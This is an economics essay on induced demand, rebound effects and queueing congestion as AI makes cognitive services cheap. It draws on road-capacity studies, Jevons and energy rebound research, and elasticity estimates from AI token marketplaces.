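# Induced demand and rebound effects when AI makes cognitive services nearly free

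## What happens to use when a service becomes cheaper

Induced demand is additional use of a service that occurs because its supply grew or it became cheaper to use. In the related rebound effect, a technology makes a service cheaper, people use more of it, and part of the expected saving in fuel, money or time disappears. Transport planners developed the first idea for roads, and energy economists developed the second for engines, heating and cars. Both are now relevant to cognitive services, meaning work such as drafting a letter, writing a program or answering a legal question, which AI systems can do for a small fraction of what a person would charge.

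A service becomes cheaper, in the sense used here, when its full cost of use falls. The full cost is everything a user must put in to get the service, including money, time, effort and skill. A free museum across town still takes an afternoon to visit. *Generated Traffic and Induced Travel* (Litman, 2025) gives the example of someone who would like to try a new restaurant downtown but buys something at the local deli instead because of the traffic. That unmade trip is latent demand, meaning use that people would like to make of a service but don't because its full cost is too high. If the city widens the road and the person now drives to the restaurant, the trip becomes induced demand.

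Litman also separates new trips from existing trips that drivers have shifted from another route or time. Shifted trips make up part of the traffic on a widened road but add nothing to the total distance travelled. The same distinction is needed for AI, because a chatbot adds to the total number of questions people ask only when they would not otherwise have asked anyone, and not when they use it instead of an accountant.

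Anthropic (2025), which develops the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025, and they estimated that 27 percent of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. Their examples were nice-to-have data dashboards, tedious documentation and testing, and exploratory projects that would not have been worth doing by hand. The figure is rough because it comes from self-reports by heavy users at the company that sells the product, and the models they used are now old. Latent demand may be larger in law. Chang (2026), in *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox*, reports that low-income Americans receive inadequate help or none for 92 percent of their civil legal problems. Some of those people would let the matter drop even if help were free, so unmet need is not quite the same as latent demand.

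### Elasticity

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by one percent, or falls when the price rises by one percent. Macmillan's *What the Price Elasticity of Demand Tells Us*, a textbook chapter, uses the example of a bridge toll that rises from $0.90 to $1.10, a 20 percent increase measured against the midpoint. If daily crossings fall from 1,100 to 900, also 20 percent, the elasticity is 1. If they fall only from 1,050 to 950, or 10 percent, perhaps because there is no other way over the river, it is 0.5. If they fall from 1,200 to 800, or 40 percent, it is 2.

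For small price changes one can simply multiply. For the price changes that AI brings, one can't. A 90 percent cut is equivalent to about 229 successive cuts of one percent, and with an elasticity of 0.5 each of those raises use by about half a percent on top of all the earlier increases. The increases compound, and the result is this formula:

new use / old use = (new price / old price)^(−elasticity)

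When the price falls to a tenth of its old level, use grows by a factor of 10 raised to the power of the elasticity. Total spending is use times price, so it is multiplied by a tenth of that factor.

| Elasticity | Use after a 90 percent price cut | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 0.32 times as much |
| 1.0 | 10 times as much | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | 3.2 times as much |

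The same price cut can reduce spending by two thirds or triple it, but use rises a lot in every row. Someone who looks only at falling spending could miss a threefold rise in use.

For simplicity, the table assumes that elasticity stays constant however far the price falls. Pressbooks' *The Price Elasticity of Demand* explains that elasticity changes from point to point along a straight-line demand curve. At a price of zero, the table's formula gives infinite use, which is impossible because people have a limited number of questions and limited time to ask them.

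The change in use also depends on the service's full cost, which includes the user's time as well as the fee. Suppose a piece of AI advice costs $1 in fees and $9 worth of the user's time to describe the problem and read the answer. Cutting the fee by 90 percent lowers the full cost from $10 to $9.10, so an elasticity of 1 gives about 10 percent more use instead of ten times as much. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (Hill, 2026) makes this argument about organisations that use AI to evaluate documents and transactions. It argues that the relevant cost is that of a usable evaluation, which includes assembling evidence and handling exceptions, and that the price of running the model may be a minor part of it. An AI system that removes the need for skill or effort can also lower the full cost greatly while its fee stays the same.

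### Rebound

The size of a rebound is the share of the expected saving that fails to arrive:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving / expected saving)

A driver buys a car that should cut fuel use by 20 percent, drives more because each mile is cheaper, and ends up using 15 percent less. The rebound is 1 − 15/20, or 25 percent.

The more elastic the use of a service is with respect to its running cost, the larger the rebound. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2014), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, note that if the use of air conditioning has an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to its running cost, increased use offsets 50 percent of a small saving. A one percent efficiency gain lowers the running cost by one percent, so people use air conditioning half a percent more, and electricity consumption falls by half a percent instead of one percent.

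When efficiency gains are large, the rebound varies widely with the elasticity of demand. Suppose a team spends 100 hours a month writing reports and AI cuts the hours per report by 90 percent, for an expected saving of 90 hours. If the team's demand for reports has an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to the time each one takes, it writes 3.2 times as many, spends 32 hours and saves 68, for a rebound of 24 percent. At an elasticity of 1, it still spends 100 hours, and the rebound is 100 percent. At 1.5, it spends 316 hours, more than three times the original amount.

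That last case, a rebound above 100 percent, is the Jevons paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who wrote about it in 1865. Energy economists also call it backfire. Writers on AI often use "Jevons paradox" for any rebound. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, for example, treats "rebound effect" and "Jevons' Paradox" as synonyms. The difference matters because a rebound of 25 percent still leaves three quarters of the saving in place. Hill warns against treating the paradox as a law, because the outcome depends on how much latent demand exists and which other costs stay high. Gillingham and colleagues add that rising use counts as rebound only if the efficiency gain caused it. AI use has grown while models became both cheaper and much better, so rising use alone does not show how much of the growth is rebound.

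Sorrell (2007), in *The Rebound Effect*, a review of more than 500 studies and reports for the UK Energy Research Centre, classifies rebounds by where the extra consumption occurs. Driving further in an efficient car is a direct rebound. Indirect rebounds include using the petrol savings to buy an overseas flight, and the extra consumption that follows when lower demand for energy reduces its price. The economy-wide rebound is the sum of direct and indirect effects, but *Expert Assessment* reserves the term for changes that transform production and consumption across whole economies. It also describes a "spare time" rebound, in which people save time instead of money and use that time for something else that consumes resources. Someone who finishes the day's email early with AI might write more email, which is a direct rebound, or go for a drive, which is an indirect one.

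### Costs that land on other people

None of the effects described so far is a harm. People use more of a cheaper service because they want to, and Gillingham and colleagues object to treating rebound as something bad that must be eliminated. In their view, the extra use leaves society worse off only if it harms others more than it benefits the users.

Economists call such costs externalities. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, describes them as good or bad effects on people who are not directly involved in a transaction. CORE Econ's textbook unit *Market successes and failures* gives the example of noisy students in the street late at night, who may disturb other people's sleep.

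Litman's work on roads gives a reason to take the exception seriously. The trips drivers make only after a road gets faster are the ones they were most willing to give up, so these trips are worth relatively little to them. Each trip still adds noise, pollution and delay. If the full cost of a service falls from $10 to $1, each additional use is worth between $1 and $10 to its user, who gains between nothing and $9. If each use also costs a stranger $5, which the user has no reason to notice, then any additional use worth less than $6 to the user leaves the two worse off in total.

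Congestion, the externality that matters most in what follows, is the delay or loss of quality that each extra user imposes on others when capacity is limited. Litman describes road traffic as growing until the delay discourages further trips, then leveling off. This happens because drivers who add to a jam also sit in it. Someone who sends an application in two minutes and then does other things feels much less of the delay, so it does less to discourage the next application.

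### Why queues grow faster than arrivals

Delay does not rise in proportion to the number of users. The standard demonstration is the simplest model in queueing theory, with one server, cases that arrive at random, and handling times that vary from case to case. MIT OpenCourseWare's *M/M/1 Queue*, a course note, derives the average time a case spends in the system, handling included:

average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

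An office that can handle 10 cases a day and receives 8 keeps each case for half a day on average. At 9.5 arrivals a day the average is two days, and at 9.9 it is ten days. Increasing arrivals by 24 percent, from 8 to 9.9 a day, makes the average case take twenty times as long.

This happens because a clerk with no cases on Monday can't save those hours for Thursday, when six arrive at once. With plenty of slack, the clerk clears each batch before the next arrives, but with very little slack the batches pile up. Once arrivals reach capacity, the formula stops working because there is no longer a stable average. An office that can handle 10 cases a day but receives 11 falls one case further behind every day.

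The steepness also helps anyone who can add capacity. According to lecture notes from the University of Bristol, the average queue is 9 at 90 percent load and 99 at 99 percent, and a small increase in the service rate near the limit shortens it greatly. In the office with 9.9 arrivals a day, raising capacity from 10 to 11 cases a day cuts the average time from ten days to less than one. The improvement may not last if arrivals keep growing. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, calculates that if the load on reviewers grows by 30 percent a year, doubling their capacity once postpones the overload by 2.6 years. The growth rate is illustrative, but the same calculation works for any steady compound growth.

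Uneven handling times also make queues longer, so a manager who watches only the average time per task can miss a growing wait after AI is introduced. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a workplace where AI produces drafts with almost no human effort, people check them, and some errors slip through and come back as repair work. In their model, the average human time per task can fall while the wait gets longer. In an invented example, eight tasks arrive a day, each takes exactly a tenth of a day, and the average wait before work starts is 0.2 days. AI then cuts the time for 95 percent of the tasks to 0.04 days, but the other 5 percent each take a full day to repair. The average time per task falls by 12 percent, but the average wait rises to 0.7 days. Bartolucci and Vivo also find that AI can let an overloaded team keep up, provided that it handles a large enough share of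 the tasks and that checking plus expected repairs takes less human time than doing the work by hand.

### Cheap to send, costly to check

The effort of writing used to limit how much text people sent to institutions, so many institutions never had to ration their attention. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026), an essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, argues that generative AI removes this limit and that recipients can't keep up. It opens with the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld, which temporarily stopped taking submissions in 2023. Schneier and Sanders also see real benefits for senders, because nearly everyone can now get the kind of writing help that rich people have always been able to hire.

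A one-in-a-hundred chance of winning $500 is worth $5, so entering a writing contest makes sense when it costs less than that. Ten hours of a writer's time costs far more, but a few minutes with an AI system may cost less. The contest's reader still needs twenty minutes per entry.

That could change, since the reader can use AI too. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) models this contest for academic journals, where authors submit whenever the expected value of reaching a human reviewer exceeds their cost of submitting. AI helps with checking and may deter some weak papers, but it also makes papers easier to write, which brings in more submissions. Delay shrinks only if AI saves more human effort than the additional papers require.

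### Per-use harm and volume harm

These pieces allow a division of the total:

total harm = (number of uses × average per-use harm) + harm to others that depends on total use

Per-use harm comes from a fault in a single output, such as a wrong dose in medical advice. Better AI reduces this harm, but the total can still rise. Naito observes that failures increase whenever volume grows faster than the error rate falls. For example, if the error rate falls from 2 percent to 0.5 percent while the number of answers grows from 1,000 to 10,000, the number of errors rises from 20 to 50.

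Volume harm, the second term, can persist even when every output is flawless. In the earlier example of an office that handles 10 cases a day, suppose arrivals rise from 8 to 9.5 a day because honest people with sound cases now find it easy to apply. The total time that each day's applicants spend in the system then rises from 4 days to 19. The newcomers bear 3 of the 15 additional days. The other 12 fall on the eight people a day who would have applied anyway, though inspection would find no fault in any single application.

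Clearer applications may be quicker to check, which has the same effect as adding capacity, but Naito notes that higher accuracy can also increase volume. If checks take a tenth less time, the office can handle 11.1 cases a day, and at 9.5 arrivals a day the average time drops from two days to 0.6. If the improvement also attracts enough new applicants to raise arrivals to 11 a day, the average time rises to nine days.

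## What roads and fuel show about induced use

Extra capacity shortens a queue only if it attracts few enough new users. Economists have measured this effect most carefully on roads. Anthony Downs suggested in 1962 that traffic on urban motorways grows in proportion to the road space provided. *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (Duranton and Turner, 2011), the best-known test, estimated how much the distance driven in a city rises when its road network grows by one percent.

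Their result is an elasticity with respect to road space, so it can't be used directly in a formula for price cuts. Road space is measured in lane kilometres, so one kilometre of a four-lane road counts as four. At an elasticity of 1, adding road space leaves each lane as full as before. At 0.5, adding 10 percent more road space leaves each lane with nearly 5 percent fewer vehicles.

### Separating cause from effect in American cities

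Duranton and Turner used federal traffic counts for interstate highways in 228 metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003. Over those twenty years, the average area's interstates grew by 12 percent, its population by 26 percent and its interstate traffic by 105 percent. Even if traffic grew in proportion to lanes (an elasticity of 1), new lanes would account for only about 12 of the 105 percentage points.

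Cities with more road have more traffic, but this comparison could misstate how much traffic roads cause. It overstates the effect if governments build roads in response to growing traffic, and understates it if they build them to help declining cities.

Duranton and Turner estimated the elasticity in three ways. Comparing cities with each other, adjusting for population and geography, gave 0.86. Comparing each city with itself over time, which removes the influence of permanent features such as climate, gave about 1. The third method used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect how much road a city has but are otherwise unrelated to how much people drive there today.

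Duranton and Turner used three old maps as instruments: the routes of exploring expeditions between 1835 and 1850, the main railway lines of 1898, and a 1947 plan for the interstate system. Many interstates follow the explorers' routes, and builders turned many abandoned railways into roads. But explorers looking for a route from San Antonio to El Paso in 1849 could hardly have anticipated commuting in 2003. Duranton and Turner predicted each city's road space from the maps, then measured how traffic varied with the predicted amount instead of the actual one. This kept recent political decisions to add or withhold roads from affecting the comparison.

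The 1947 planners wanted to connect large cities, which have more traffic anyway, so the maps are useful only after adjusting for population. With adjustments for population and geography, the elasticity is 1.03. The margin of error runs from roughly 0.8 to 1.25, and the explorers' routes alone give 0.75, so the estimates support an elasticity close to one but don't establish that it is exactly one.

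The estimates from the old maps are 0.1 to 0.2 higher than those from direct comparison. This suggests that, contrary to what one might expect, governments have built slightly more road where demand was weaker. It fits the same two economists' earlier finding that road building increased in cities where employment had suffered.

For other major urban roads the elasticity is lower, between 0.67 and 0.89. But the old maps don't predict how many of these roads a city has, so Duranton and Turner could only compare cities directly. For interstates, direct comparison gave a lower figure than the method using the maps, so the difference in method may explain as much of the gap as the type of road does.

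They also worked out where the extra traffic comes from when a city's interstates grow by 10 percent.

| Source of the extra interstate traffic | Share of the increase |
|---|---|
| Residents driving more | 9 to 39 percent |
| Lorries and other commercial traffic | 19 to 29 percent |
| People moving to the city | 5 to 21 percent |
| Traffic diverted from other roads | 0 to 10 percent |

The ranges are wide because the data leave much uncertain. The upper figure for residents, for example, assumes that all their additional driving is on interstates. The upper figures add up to 99 percent and the lower ones to 33, so these sources explain nearly all the added traffic only if the true shares lie near the top of every range. The small share for diversion is more informative because it means most of the traffic is new to the city's roads. Some of it is not new to the country, since a family that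 moves to a city with better roads brings driving it would otherwise have done elsewhere.

If new lanes fill up, the road space freed when drivers switch to buses should fill up too. Duranton and Turner also tested this, and found no sign that cities with more buses have less interstate traffic. To separate cause from effect, they relied partly on each city's vote for George McGovern in the 1972 presidential election, because cities that voted heavily for him later invested more in public transport.

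### Europe, Japan and the dispute over one number

In *Congestion in highways when tolls and railroads matter*, Garcia-López, Pasidis and Viladecans-Marsal (2021) found on average the same effect in European cities as in the United States, even though European cities are denser and their residents drive less. The effect held both when cities built longer highways and when they added lanes to existing ones. The study covered 545 cities between 1985 and 2005 and used Roman roads, fifteenth-century trade routes of the Holy Roman Empire, postal roads of 1810 and railways of 1870 as instruments. It also cites Hsu and Zhang (2014), who estimated an elasticity of about one for Japanese cities.

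In European cities, induced traffic was considerably smaller where drivers were charged for road use, and congestion fell where rail and underground lines expanded. The finding on tolls is suggestive, but the toll data cover only 2005, and most European tolls are meant to pay for the road rather than manage demand. The finding on public transport seems to contradict the American one. This may be partly because Duranton and Turner mainly counted buses, as too few American cities had light rail for a useful comparison.

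These studies infer congestion from the amount of traffic instead of measuring speed, because nobody has speed records for hundreds of cities over twenty years. Where speed data are available, they can show a similar pattern. The Victoria Transport Policy Institute cites a 2021 study by Metz of London's orbital motorway, the M25, where traffic rose by up to 23 percent within two to three years of a widening and speeds did not improve as planners had projected.

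Earlier American studies, which mostly looked at counties or whole states, generally put the elasticity lower, between 0.3 and 0.7. In California the choice of figure affects what a road costs, because the state now treats additional driving as environmental damage that the road's promoters must offset. A state-endorsed calculator applies an elasticity of 1 to freeway projects. *Induced Travel Estimation Revisited* (Manville, 2024) gives an example in which 20 new lane miles east of Los Angeles add 100 million vehicle miles a year, which would be costly to offset.

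A regional planning body convened a panel of eight experts, run by Manville, to decide whether an elasticity of 1 suits lanes with variable tolls. The panel found no empirical research on such lanes and spent most of its time arguing about ordinary ones. The academics largely accepted the figure, while the practitioners largely doubted it. Some doubters pointed out that driving has been falling in many places. Manville replies that this confuses the total demand for driving with its response to new lanes, and that either can change without the other.

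A better objection is that one number can't fit every road. Manville agrees that individual projects will depart from the average, but thinks critics need a specific reason to expect that in a given case. Caltrans, the state's transport department, has researchers looking for such reasons. They are examining whether highways outside the interstate system need a lower figure, how the estimates change without lorries, and whether lane miles are the right measure for bottlenecks such as bridges and tunnels. The evidence so far does not clearly support a lower figure for smaller roads. Volker, Kim and Hernandez Rios (2025), in *Exploring the Induced Travel Effects from Minor Arterials, Auxiliary Lanes, and Interchanges*, found eight studies that include minor arterial roads, and together these indicate that the elasticity could be similar to that of larger roads.

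British officials have changed their minds more than once about whether to count induced traffic. Goodwin (2026), in *Impact of Induced Demand on Benefits*, a review for the UK Department for Transport, quotes a 1938 government study of London's Great West Road. As soon as the new road opened, it carried four and a half times as many vehicles as the old route, yet traffic on the old route did not fall. By 1968 the transport ministry was advising planners that large schemes often generate 5 to 25 percent more traffic than the normal forecast. In the late 1970s it stopped counting the effect in most appraisals, for reasons Goodwin has not been able to discover. An official committee persuaded it to start again in 1994.

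The British experience also shows how easily an evaluator can miss induced use. From about 2002, National Highways, which runs England's main roads, looked for induced traffic by comparing actual traffic with the forecast made before construction. It reported no sign of induced traffic on most schemes. But in those years the official forecasts overestimated traffic growth everywhere. Suppose planners forecast 12,000 vehicles a day, but ordinary growth brings only 10,500 and the new lanes attract another 1,000. The count of 11,500 is below the forecast, so the evaluator wrongly concludes that the road induced no traffic.

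In 2024 National Highways adopted the method its critics had recommended, which compares each improved road with national and regional trends. Goodwin wants it to recalculate the results for about 100 completed projects. Anyone who judges AI's effect on a workload against a forecast, instead of against similar workloads without AI, would make the same mistake.

Goodwin also objects to the British practice of assuming that total van and lorry traffic never responds to new roads. Duranton and Turner's results strongly support the objection, because lorry traffic in their data responds at least as much as other traffic. In their preferred estimate, 10 percent more interstate highway brings 23 percent more lorry traffic, and the average of their estimates is about 15 percent. Businesses have a direct reason to use any time they save. If a van driver can fit in another call before the end of the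 day, the firm will usually schedule one.

### Coal, heating and cars

Jevons wrote *The Coal Question* (1865) because he feared that Britain would run out of cheap coal. He argued that each improvement in the steam engine had raised coal consumption, because an engine that burns less coal makes steam power cheaper and people then use it for more purposes. He called the common reply that better engines would make the coal last longer "wholly a confusion of ideas".

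One of Jevons's main examples was Scottish iron. Between 1830 and 1863, ironmakers cut the coal they used per ton to less than a third, while their total coal consumption rose tenfold, so output must have grown more than thirtyfold. If cheaper iron had caused all of that growth, and its price had fallen by as much as two thirds, the elasticity of demand would have been about 3. Coal was only one of the costs of making iron, so the price probably fell by less, and the elasticity would have had to be even higher. More likely, railways, shipbuilding and growing exports caused much of the growth. Jevons showed that efficiency and consumption can rise together, but not that greater efficiency caused all of the rise in consumption.

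Modern estimates for households are much lower. In a 2007 review, Sorrell put the direct rebound for heating, cooling and cars in rich countries below 30 percent, and perhaps nearer 10 percent for cars. In the 2016 version of their review, Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner found little support for the idea that efficiency gains raise total energy use.

Estimates for whole economies are higher because they include indirect effects, such as the growth of industries that use the cheaper energy. Brockway and colleagues, in *Energy Efficiency and Economy-wide Rebound Effects* (2021), concluded that economy-wide rebound may cancel more than half of the expected energy savings. The studies behind that conclusion use widely different methods, and many rely on simulated economies whose results depend on the modeller's assumptions. The household estimates rely more on observed behaviour but omit most indirect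 effects. The two sets of estimates are therefore compatible, and in both a substantial part of the saving usually remains.

Full Jevons cases are rare partly because fuel is only a fraction of the full cost of use. Suppose fuel accounts for a quarter of the full cost of driving, and the driver's time and the car account for the rest. An engine that uses 10 percent less fuel per kilometre then lowers the full cost by only 2.5 percent. To burn as much fuel as before, people would have to drive 11 percent further, which requires an elasticity of more than 4 with respect to the full cost.

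People also run out of uses for a cheaper service. Once a house is warm, cheaper heating does little to make its owners want it warmer. Sorrell found larger rebounds among poorer households, which are more likely to have been going without. He also expected larger rebounds from technologies with many possible uses, such as steam engines when they were first spreading, than from technologies like loft insulation. Jevons may therefore have been right about steam engines, even though his argument is wrong for most boilers and cars.

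Extra driving uses up nearly all the benefit of a wider road but only a small part of the benefit of a more efficient engine. One reason is that a wider road saves time, and the time a trip takes is worth more to drivers than the fuel it uses. Another is that each additional driver slows the road for everyone, so drivers can lose their time saving without making any extra trips themselves. Owners of efficient cars lose part of their fuel saving only through their own extra driving, because an engine stays just as efficient when other people buy one.

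### What induced trips are worth

Duranton and Turner conclude from an elasticity of one that new roads are unlikely to relieve congestion. The roads can still be useful because, as Goodwin points out, people who make induced trips do so because they benefit from them. Several members of Manville's panel, including one who had helped to estimate the elasticity of one, were uneasy about treating driving purely as a harm. Goodwin also notes that railway and bus companies rarely worry about induced demand. They mostly welcome the extra passengers that a better service attracts, except where trains or buses are already crowded.

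Planners value induced trips with the "rule of a half". Suppose widening a road cuts the full cost of a trip from $10 to $9. Each new traveller gains between nothing and $1. If these gains are spread evenly over that range, they average 50 cents, or half the fall in cost.

Now suppose that 1,000 people a day already used the road, and that the cost of a trip would have fallen from $10 to $8 if nobody else had come. An appraisal that ignores induced traffic would estimate the benefit at $2,000 a day. But 100 new drivers slow everyone down until the cost settles at $9. The existing drivers save $1,000 a day, and the new drivers gain $50 between them. If each new trip also causes $1 of pollution, the road's total benefit is $950 a day, less than half of that estimate. The road is still worth having if it costs less than $950 a day to build and maintain.

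In this example the new drivers gain $50 but reduce the existing drivers' savings by $1,000. Goodwin reports that this imbalance is usual on congested roads, where a small change in traffic has a large effect on delay. On an empty road the new drivers would slow nobody down, and their trips would be a net gain unless other harms, such as pollution, outweighed the benefits.

If delay returned all the way to its old level, a trip would again cost $10. Existing drivers would save nothing, and new drivers would gain almost nothing, because the trip is worth almost exactly $10 to them. Delay can return to its old level only if a great many people value the trip at nearly the same amount. Duranton and Turner argued in an earlier version of their paper that long-run demand for driving in cities is roughly like this, provided that doubling both roads and traffic leaves the cost of a trip unchanged.

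Goodwin finds a perfectly elastic demand curve absurd, because it implies a road that is empty at one cost and overflowing at a slightly lower one. He sat on the 1994 committee that used it as a limiting case, and he now apologises for accepting it. The estimates can't settle the question, because an elasticity of 0.9 fits the American data about as well as 1 does, and 0.9 would leave drivers with a small gain from each new lane.

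A driver who sees the same traffic jam before and after a road is widened may still have benefited. If the city's population grew in the meantime, the jam might have been longer without the new lanes. The right comparison is between the city with the wider road and the same city without it. But Goodwin warns that planners who treat traffic growth as fixed overestimate how bad the jam would have become without the widening, because worsening delays would have discouraged some of that growth.

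### When these findings transfer

The evidence from roads and fuel is most relevant to services that many people have gone without. Households that couldn't afford to heat their homes properly respond more to cheaper heating than those that were already warm. The estimates for interstates also decline over time, from about 1.2 in 1983 to 0.9 in 2003. The decline could be due to chance, but one explanation Duranton and Turner offer is that governments built the most useful roads first. By the same reasoning, cheap AI should induce more use of services that most people could never afford than of those they already used as much as they wanted.

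The new use must also draw on something that people share and don't pay for, or it harms few people besides those who choose it. Roads without tolls are one example, and the attention of an official who has to read every letter is another. The smaller effect in European cities with tolls is consistent with this condition, although those cities may also differ in other ways.

Both responses take time. The 1994 committee concluded that induced traffic may double between the first and fifth years after a road opens, because people can change their route in a day but take years to change jobs or move house. Goodwin notes that income takes about twenty years to have its full effect on car ownership. Studies of AI that cover only a year or two may therefore miss much of the response, particularly where organisations must change their procedures before they can use AI fully.

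The fuel and road studies apply to different parts of the problem. An AI system that drafts letters at lower cost is like a more efficient engine, and the fuel estimates suggest that people will usually keep part of the saving. Hiring more staff to read the letters is like widening a road, and the evidence from roads is less encouraging.

The office described earlier can handle 10 cases a day, receives 9.5 and takes an average of two days per case. If its capacity rose by 10 percent and arrivals did too, as the road estimates would suggest, the average time would fall only to 1.8 days, though the office would serve about one more person a day. If arrivals stayed the same, the average would fall to 0.7 days. Arrivals could rise by more than 10 percent, because people who leave the paperwork to an AI system are less discouraged by delay than drivers are.

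## How far demand for AI grows as its price falls

Economists who study demand for AI have only about three years of data, far less than road researchers had, but the data are detailed. AI companies bill developers by the token, which is a word or part of a word, and some marketplaces publish how many tokens each model handles.

### Prices and use since 2023

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies OpenRouter, a marketplace where app developers buy access to hundreds of models, and checks many of its findings against data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The price of the cheapest model that could match GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell to about a thousandth of its starting level in two years. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that prices have fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance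 held fixed.

Most customers did not keep buying GPT-4's level of ability, so these figures overstate how much cheaper AI became for them. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) estimates that the price of a model with constant ability, speed and other features fell by 71 percent a year between early 2024 and October 2026, equivalent to about 12-fold over two years. The average price customers paid per token fell by only 17 percent a year. Developers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. They release new models that offer more for the money, and customers have taken most of the gain as better answers rather than lower prices.

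A customer who upgrades in this way saves little money but doesn't necessarily produce more text. People whose inboxes are filling up are much better off with this customer than with one who keeps the old quality and sends ten times as many letters.

Use has still grown enormously. According to Zhang and colleagues, OpenRouter handled 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion in October 2026, nearly 14,000 times as many. Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate that the marketplace accounts for just under 1 percent of paid model use, so it could have grown by taking customers from elsewhere. But its token volume grew no faster than the volume Google reports across its products.

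Spending has risen too. Zhang and colleagues cite figures that imply revenue has grown about threefold a year at OpenAI and 4.5-fold at Anthropic. American firms told the Atlanta Fed (2026) that they spent $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026. Supply has kept pace. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings, reports that the capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in one year. The computing power behind that capacity grew only 2.6-fold, and the rest of the increase came from using it more efficiently.

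### Why growth is not elasticity

An elasticity estimated by dividing the growth in use by the fall in price depends heavily on which price one uses. For OpenRouter's growth, the formula for large price changes gives three very different answers.

| Price | Fall from February 2024 to October 2026 | Elasticity if the price explained all growth |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest model at GPT-4's level | 10,000-fold, if the earlier pace continued | 1.0 |
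| Model of constant quality | 27-fold | 2.9 |
| Average price paid per token | 1.6-fold | 19 |

An elasticity of 19 is implausible because it would mean that a 10 percent price cut raises use more than sevenfold. Something other than price must have caused much of the growth.

Growing awareness is one possible reason that demand for AI has risen. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) reports that nearly 40 percent of American adults under 65 said they used AI tools by late 2024, a faster spread than that of personal computers or the internet at a comparable stage. ChatGPT has had a free version since its launch, so a lower fee can't explain why most of its users started using it. Quality also improved, and a model that can finish a programming task attracts customers who would have paid nothing for one that couldn't.

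Suppose the price of AI halves and use quadruples. The apparent elasticity is 2, which implies that the price cut raised spending. But if better models and new users would have doubled use at the old price, the price cut accounts for only the second doubling. The true elasticity is then 1, and the price cut didn't change total spending.

Tokens are also a poor measure of how much people ask of AI. Reasoning models generate many intermediate tokens before they answer, and customers pay for them. If the price per token falls by 90 percent but a new model needs ten times as many tokens for each answer, the price of an answer stays the same, and token use rises tenfold even if people ask no more questions. Most harms from volume depend on how many finished letters, programs or applications AI produces, which token counts don't measure.

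### Direct estimates

A better method is to find price differences unrelated to quality. Demirer and colleagues used open models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies host the same open model at different prices, and a customer who picks a cheaper host gets essentially the same answers.

The data cover 32,539 combinations of host, model and day. Comparing all of them on the same date gives an elasticity of 0.55, which is too low because better models tend to cost more and attract more use. Comparing only hosts of the same model raises it to 1.08. The preferred estimate also adjusts for lasting differences between hosts and for anything that affected a model as a whole on a given day. It finds that a host whose price was 1 percent lower handled 1.11 percent more tokens, with a margin of error from roughly 0.7 to 1.5 percent.

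Demirer and colleagues see little room in the short run for a Jevons effect, which would require an elasticity above 1 across the whole market. The elasticity for a single host is barely above 1, and the market's must be lower because much of the extra use at a cheaper host comes from other hosts. OpenRouter also routes some requests automatically to cheaper hosts, so part of the measured response comes from its software and not from customers' decisions.

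The argument is sound for day-to-day price changes, but it is little help in predicting what happens when a firm spends a year working out how to use AI and then builds it into every product. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that the long-run response could be much larger. That possibility seems worth taking seriously, because induced traffic on roads kept growing for years.

Zhang and colleagues use newer data to compare models, adjusting for measured ability, speed and other features. They find an elasticity of about 0.7 for the typical model, which is probably too low. At 0.7, a developer that raised its price by 10 percent would sell only about 7 percent less, so it would earn more revenue from less work. Profit-seeking firms should already have raised their prices until that stopped being true. Expensive models probably have advantages that the benchmarks miss, which makes customers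 look less sensitive to price than they are.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for an event that could help them isolate the effect of AI prices, as the old maps had for roads. The Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to provide one in January 2025, when it released strong models at about a tenth of its rivals' prices. But the rivals hardly changed their list prices. When they applied the same method to every other eight-week period in their data, they got similar results, so the DeepSeek release provided no particular evidence about the effect of price.

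Quality, by contrast, has a very large effect in their estimates. An improvement of one standard deviation in ability, roughly a year's progress in the models customers use, multiplies a model's share of use by about fifteen. Price would have to fall about fiftyfold to have the same effect, or about twelvefold if the true price effect is nearer to the 1.11 that Demirer and colleagues found. These figures describe how customers choose between models, but they make it hard to believe that price alone drove the growth in total use.

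Two other analyses of OpenRouter data reach similar conclusions. *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, by the blogger whoisnnamdi, estimates an elasticity of almost exactly 1 and finds that price explains only 18 percent of the variation in a given model's use. *State of AI* (2026), based on 100 trillion tokens, describes overall demand as inelastic but reports some evidence of a Jevons paradox for very cheap, fast models.

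New model releases provide some support for that exception. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. Google's cheap and fast Gemini 2.0 Flash, released the same month, seemed to add to total use without displacing much use of other models. Demirer and colleagues found an abnormally large rise in total tokens after only one release, that of xAI's cheap coding model Grok Code Fast 1. A new customer arriving in the same week could produce the same pattern, so this is only a hint of latent demand at low prices.

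Economists have found that constant-quality prices fell, that use and spending rose, and that customers switch readily between suppliers. Nobody has yet measured how much less AI the world would use if prices had stayed at their 2024 level. Lower prices may have caused the rise in total spending, but the existing data are not enough to establish that.

### Electricity

*AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency projection that data centres will use 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 415 in 2024. The projection includes growth from every cause, so it isn't an estimate of rebound.

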